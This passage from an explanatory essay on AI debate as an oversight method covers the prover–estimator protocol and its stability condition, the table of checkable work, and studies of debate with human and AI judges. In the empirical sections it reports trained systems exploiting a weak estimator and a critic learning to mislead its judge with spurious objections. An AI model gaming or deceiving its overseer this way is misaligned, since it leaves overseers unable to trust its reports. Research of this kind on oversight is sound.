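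The same problem affects a tree of workers. According to Barnes, the equivalent is a split that includes questions the model can't answer. One tree may use such a split and get the wrong answer, while another uses a good split and gets the right answer. Sometimes the only way to tell them apart is to examine the whole tree.

### Estimating where the error might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this problem by not requiring the critic to find the flaw. One system, the prover, gives an answer and splits its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels its estimate too high or too low. It splits that subclaim, and the process repeats until a person can judge the last claim directly. The prover gains points in proportion to the size of the error if it was right about the direction, and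 loses points in the same proportion if it was wrong.

Suppose a prover splits an argument for a false conclusion into ten subclaims, each of those into ten, and each of those into ten again. One of the 1,000 final steps is bad, and neither system knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true in the first round, 99% in the second and 99.9% in the third. If the prover says that 99.9% is too low, a person will find the step sound 999 times out of 1,000, and the prover will gain 0.001 points each time. In the remaining case, it will lose 0.999. On average, it gains

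0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0

Claiming that the estimate is too high also gains nothing on average. The estimator can identify the conclusion as false without having to locate the error, because it also estimates how the truth of each subclaim depends on the others. If exactly one of ten subclaims is wrong and the argument needs all ten, the conclusion fails even though each subclaim is 90% likely to be true.

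An honest prover who knows all the answers can defeat an estimator that unfairly doubts the subclaims, by choosing the one the estimator doubts most. But if an argument needs all ten of its subclaims, the estimator can reject the conclusion while giving each subclaim only a 10% chance of being wrong, so the prover gains little by exposing any one doubt. The method therefore requires arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. When all ten subclaims are necessary, ρ is 10.

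Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies of a drug show that it works. Suppose 40 of 60 studies are favourable. The majority disappears only if ten of the 40 are wrong. If those ten could be any of the 40, each favourable study has a one in four chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. With three rounds of debate, the number of debates needed before training has a useful signal grows roughly as ρ³. ρ³ is 64 when ρ is 4 and 1,000 when ρ is 10, though the exact number of debates also depends on factors this estimate leaves out.

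If the prover has only an unstable argument, it loses even when it is right. This makes the method safer but less useful, and it rules out most mathematical proofs, because one bad step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring a Lean proof for mathematical subclaims and using their debate method for the rest.

The guarantee also applies only to what the systems learn to do on average, so the judge can still be wrong in a particular debate. The proof's bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

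### Tests with AI systems

The only direct test among these studies went badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words, with stronger models standing in for the human judge. The two systems exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information, rather than learning to reason truthfully. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training teaches. They may be right, but both systems were versions of a model with only one billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed even to give a valid probability. The result is therefore weak evidence about what much larger models could learn.

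Simpler debates have worked better with human judges. Carro and colleagues asked 507 people about unfamiliar scientific topics, such as whether supersonic aircraft had ever been in commercial use. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, participants chose the right answer 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. A single adviser who argued for one answer didn't help. Among AI judges, accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4. Each debate was at most about 600 words and the judges read all of it, so the study tests arguing both sides more than checking work in pieces.

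In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested AI judges on code, logic and mathematics. Debate did better than a single adviser, but only when the judge was already fairly capable. An earlier version of the paper reports that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and that removing the later replies made almost no difference. The critic seems to help mainly by telling the judge where to look. The earlier version also warns that judges should verify a criticism before accepting it.

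A critic rewarded for winning may learn to exploit the judge's trust. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that training through debate made a model's best answers more accurate and stopped them from getting worse as training continued. But it also describes a similar experiment on mathematical problems, where the answers improved while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Stronger models may make this problem worse. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in skill, but all four games succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

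### What is easier to check than to produce

A judge has one large advantage over a worker in Relay or Mosaic, which is that somebody who has seen the whole problem has already split it. Ought's experts had read the entire review before they wrote their subclaims. The judges didn't need to find an approach, the step that has given short-lived workers and AI researchers the most trouble. How much this helps depends on what a flaw looks like in the finished work.

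| Kind of work | Typical flaw | Can a judge find it by looking at one piece? |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | A step that doesn't follow | Yes, and a program can check every step |
| A computer program | An input that gives the wrong result | Yes, once somebody has found the input |
| A factual claim about a long text | A passage that contradicts it | Yes, if the passage is short and clear |
| A conclusion from many separate studies | Many of the studies are faulty | Yes, by checking a sample |
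| A long informal argument that needs every step | One bad step | Only if somebody knows where it is |
| A summary of a novel | A missing theme or a confusing whole | Rarely |

Sampling works for the drug studies because the conclusion can still hold if a few of them are wrong. If ten of the 40 favourable studies are wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one bad study. If the 1,000-step argument has one bad step, checking ten steps at random would give her only a 1% chance of finding it.

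Omissions are harder to classify, because a critic can sometimes turn one into a piece that a judge can check. If every clause in the baker's contract with the café is fine, people who each read one clause would approve them all. But a critic who knows about bakeries could say that the contract doesn't cover the end of the lease on her oven. A judge who knows nothing about bakeries could confirm this by searching the contract for any mention of equipment. Ought planned something similar for its next experiment, in which the second expert could reply with claims as well as quotes.
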